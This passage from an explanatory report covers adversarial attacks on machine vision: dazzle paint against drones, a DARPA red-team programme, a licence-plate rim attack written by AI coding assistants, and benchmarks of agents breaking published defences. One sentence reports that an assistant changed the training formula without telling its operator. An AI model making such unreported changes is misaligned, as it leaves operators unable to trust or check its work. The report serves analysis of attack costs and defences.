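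The 100-foot limit is less reassuring for attack drones, which fly close to their targets. In June 2026, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described Russian trucks with disruptive paint apparently meant to confuse machine vision. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that such a truck no longer looks like the pictures in the training data. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until the other side retrains its model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles.

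The idea predates the stripes. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Russia put tyres on the wings of valuable aircraft in 2023, and that the technology chief of US Central Command later cited the tyres as a classic way to confuse computer vision.

The striped trucks show that an army considers machine vision worth deceiving, but the reports do not establish that the paint works because they give no count of drones that missed. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the stripes, so the evidence for computed patterns stays at "models only". The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely, and a pilot may find a striped truck easier to spot than a green one. Fooling the software will become more useful as drones choose more of their own targets.

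On its *SABER* programme page, the US military's research agency, DARPA, describes the operational risks of adversarial attacks as largely unknown, because nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The programme is building a red team to test autonomous ground and air systems. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract under the programme, which includes field tests.

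The chance of use still rates "high" because an army can recover a crashed drone. If the drone carries its model on board, the army may gain the white-box access that Raff and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary attackers. The army can then test new paint on the captured model before sending out a truck.

### What coding agents change

Until recently, an attacker needed to understand machine learning or hire someone who did. AI coding agents, which write and run programs from plain instructions, now do much of the technical work. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) had commercial assistants write all the code for an attack on an open-source plate reader. The assistants also suggested the two main technical ideas. The attack uses a printed rim that sits behind the plate and shows around its edge without covering the plate.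 It cost less than $100, about half of it for printing, and one person labelled the 300 training photographs in a few hours.

They made one rim to stop the software from reading the plate and another to make it read a chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters.

| Test | Fall in correct reads | Chosen number read |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| Printed, all conditions | 49.2% | 13.8% |
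| Printed, best light for each rim | 60.0% | 17.8% |

These white-box results cover one car, one plate and one program, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to test the rims on commercial readers. If the software read every plate without a rim, and the rim halved that rate independently at each camera, a driver who passed five cameras would still have about a 97 per cent chance of having the plate read correctly at least once.

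The attack did worst at night with a camera flash, when the disruptive rim raised the number of correct reads by 35 per cent. The plate reflected the flash brightly, and the rim apparently helped the software find it. Many commercial plate readers light the plate with infrared, so police use may be closer to this test than to the one in sunshine, where the attack succeeded. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expect a reflective rim to solve this problem, but they did not test one.

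They argue that the rim is legal in Texas because it covers no part of the plate. But it would probably break Florida's law against material around a plate that interferes with detecting it. Breaking the camera instead is also risky. Flock's chief executive told OPB that vandals are committing a felony.

The experiment shows that two people could build such an attack cheaply with AI assistance. It does not measure how much the assistants reduced the skill required, because nobody attempted the same task without them and no group of beginners took part. One of the assistants added a step to the training formula without telling its operator. A beginner might never notice such a change, even if it made the attack fail.

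*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures the agents' ability more broadly. It gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences, plus 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The agents had to produce images that defeated each defence. In the first version, the best agent broke 21 per cent of the real defences. In the version published later that year (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents broke 37 per cent of the real defences and 87 per cent of the exercises.

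Models improved quickly on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 per cent of them and its successor Opus 4 broke 30 per cent, although the two scored almost the same on the exercises. Both models are now old, so current agents probably do considerably better. But the benchmark gives the agent the defence's code and lets it alter pixels directly. It therefore measures skill that an attacker can now rent, but not the difficulty of getting access to the target or how much an attack weakens when printed.

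AI agents are also starting to be used for physical attacks. *MAGIC* divides an attack on driving models among several agents, including one that designs patches with an image generator and another that places them in the scene.

All this mainly lowers C, the development cost in the attacker's calculation. In the earlier example, a computed pattern that cost $2,000 to develop and was only slightly better than a simple trick paid for itself after 100 attempts. If an agent cuts that cost to $100, the pattern pays for itself after five attempts, and a vendor's quarterly update now comes too late to make the work unprofitable.

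Reducing the work needed to develop an adversarial pattern helps attackers most where they can test the pattern privately and use it many times, as with account opening and licence plate readers. It helps much less at a border gate, where development was not the main obstacle and the traveller still gets only one try.
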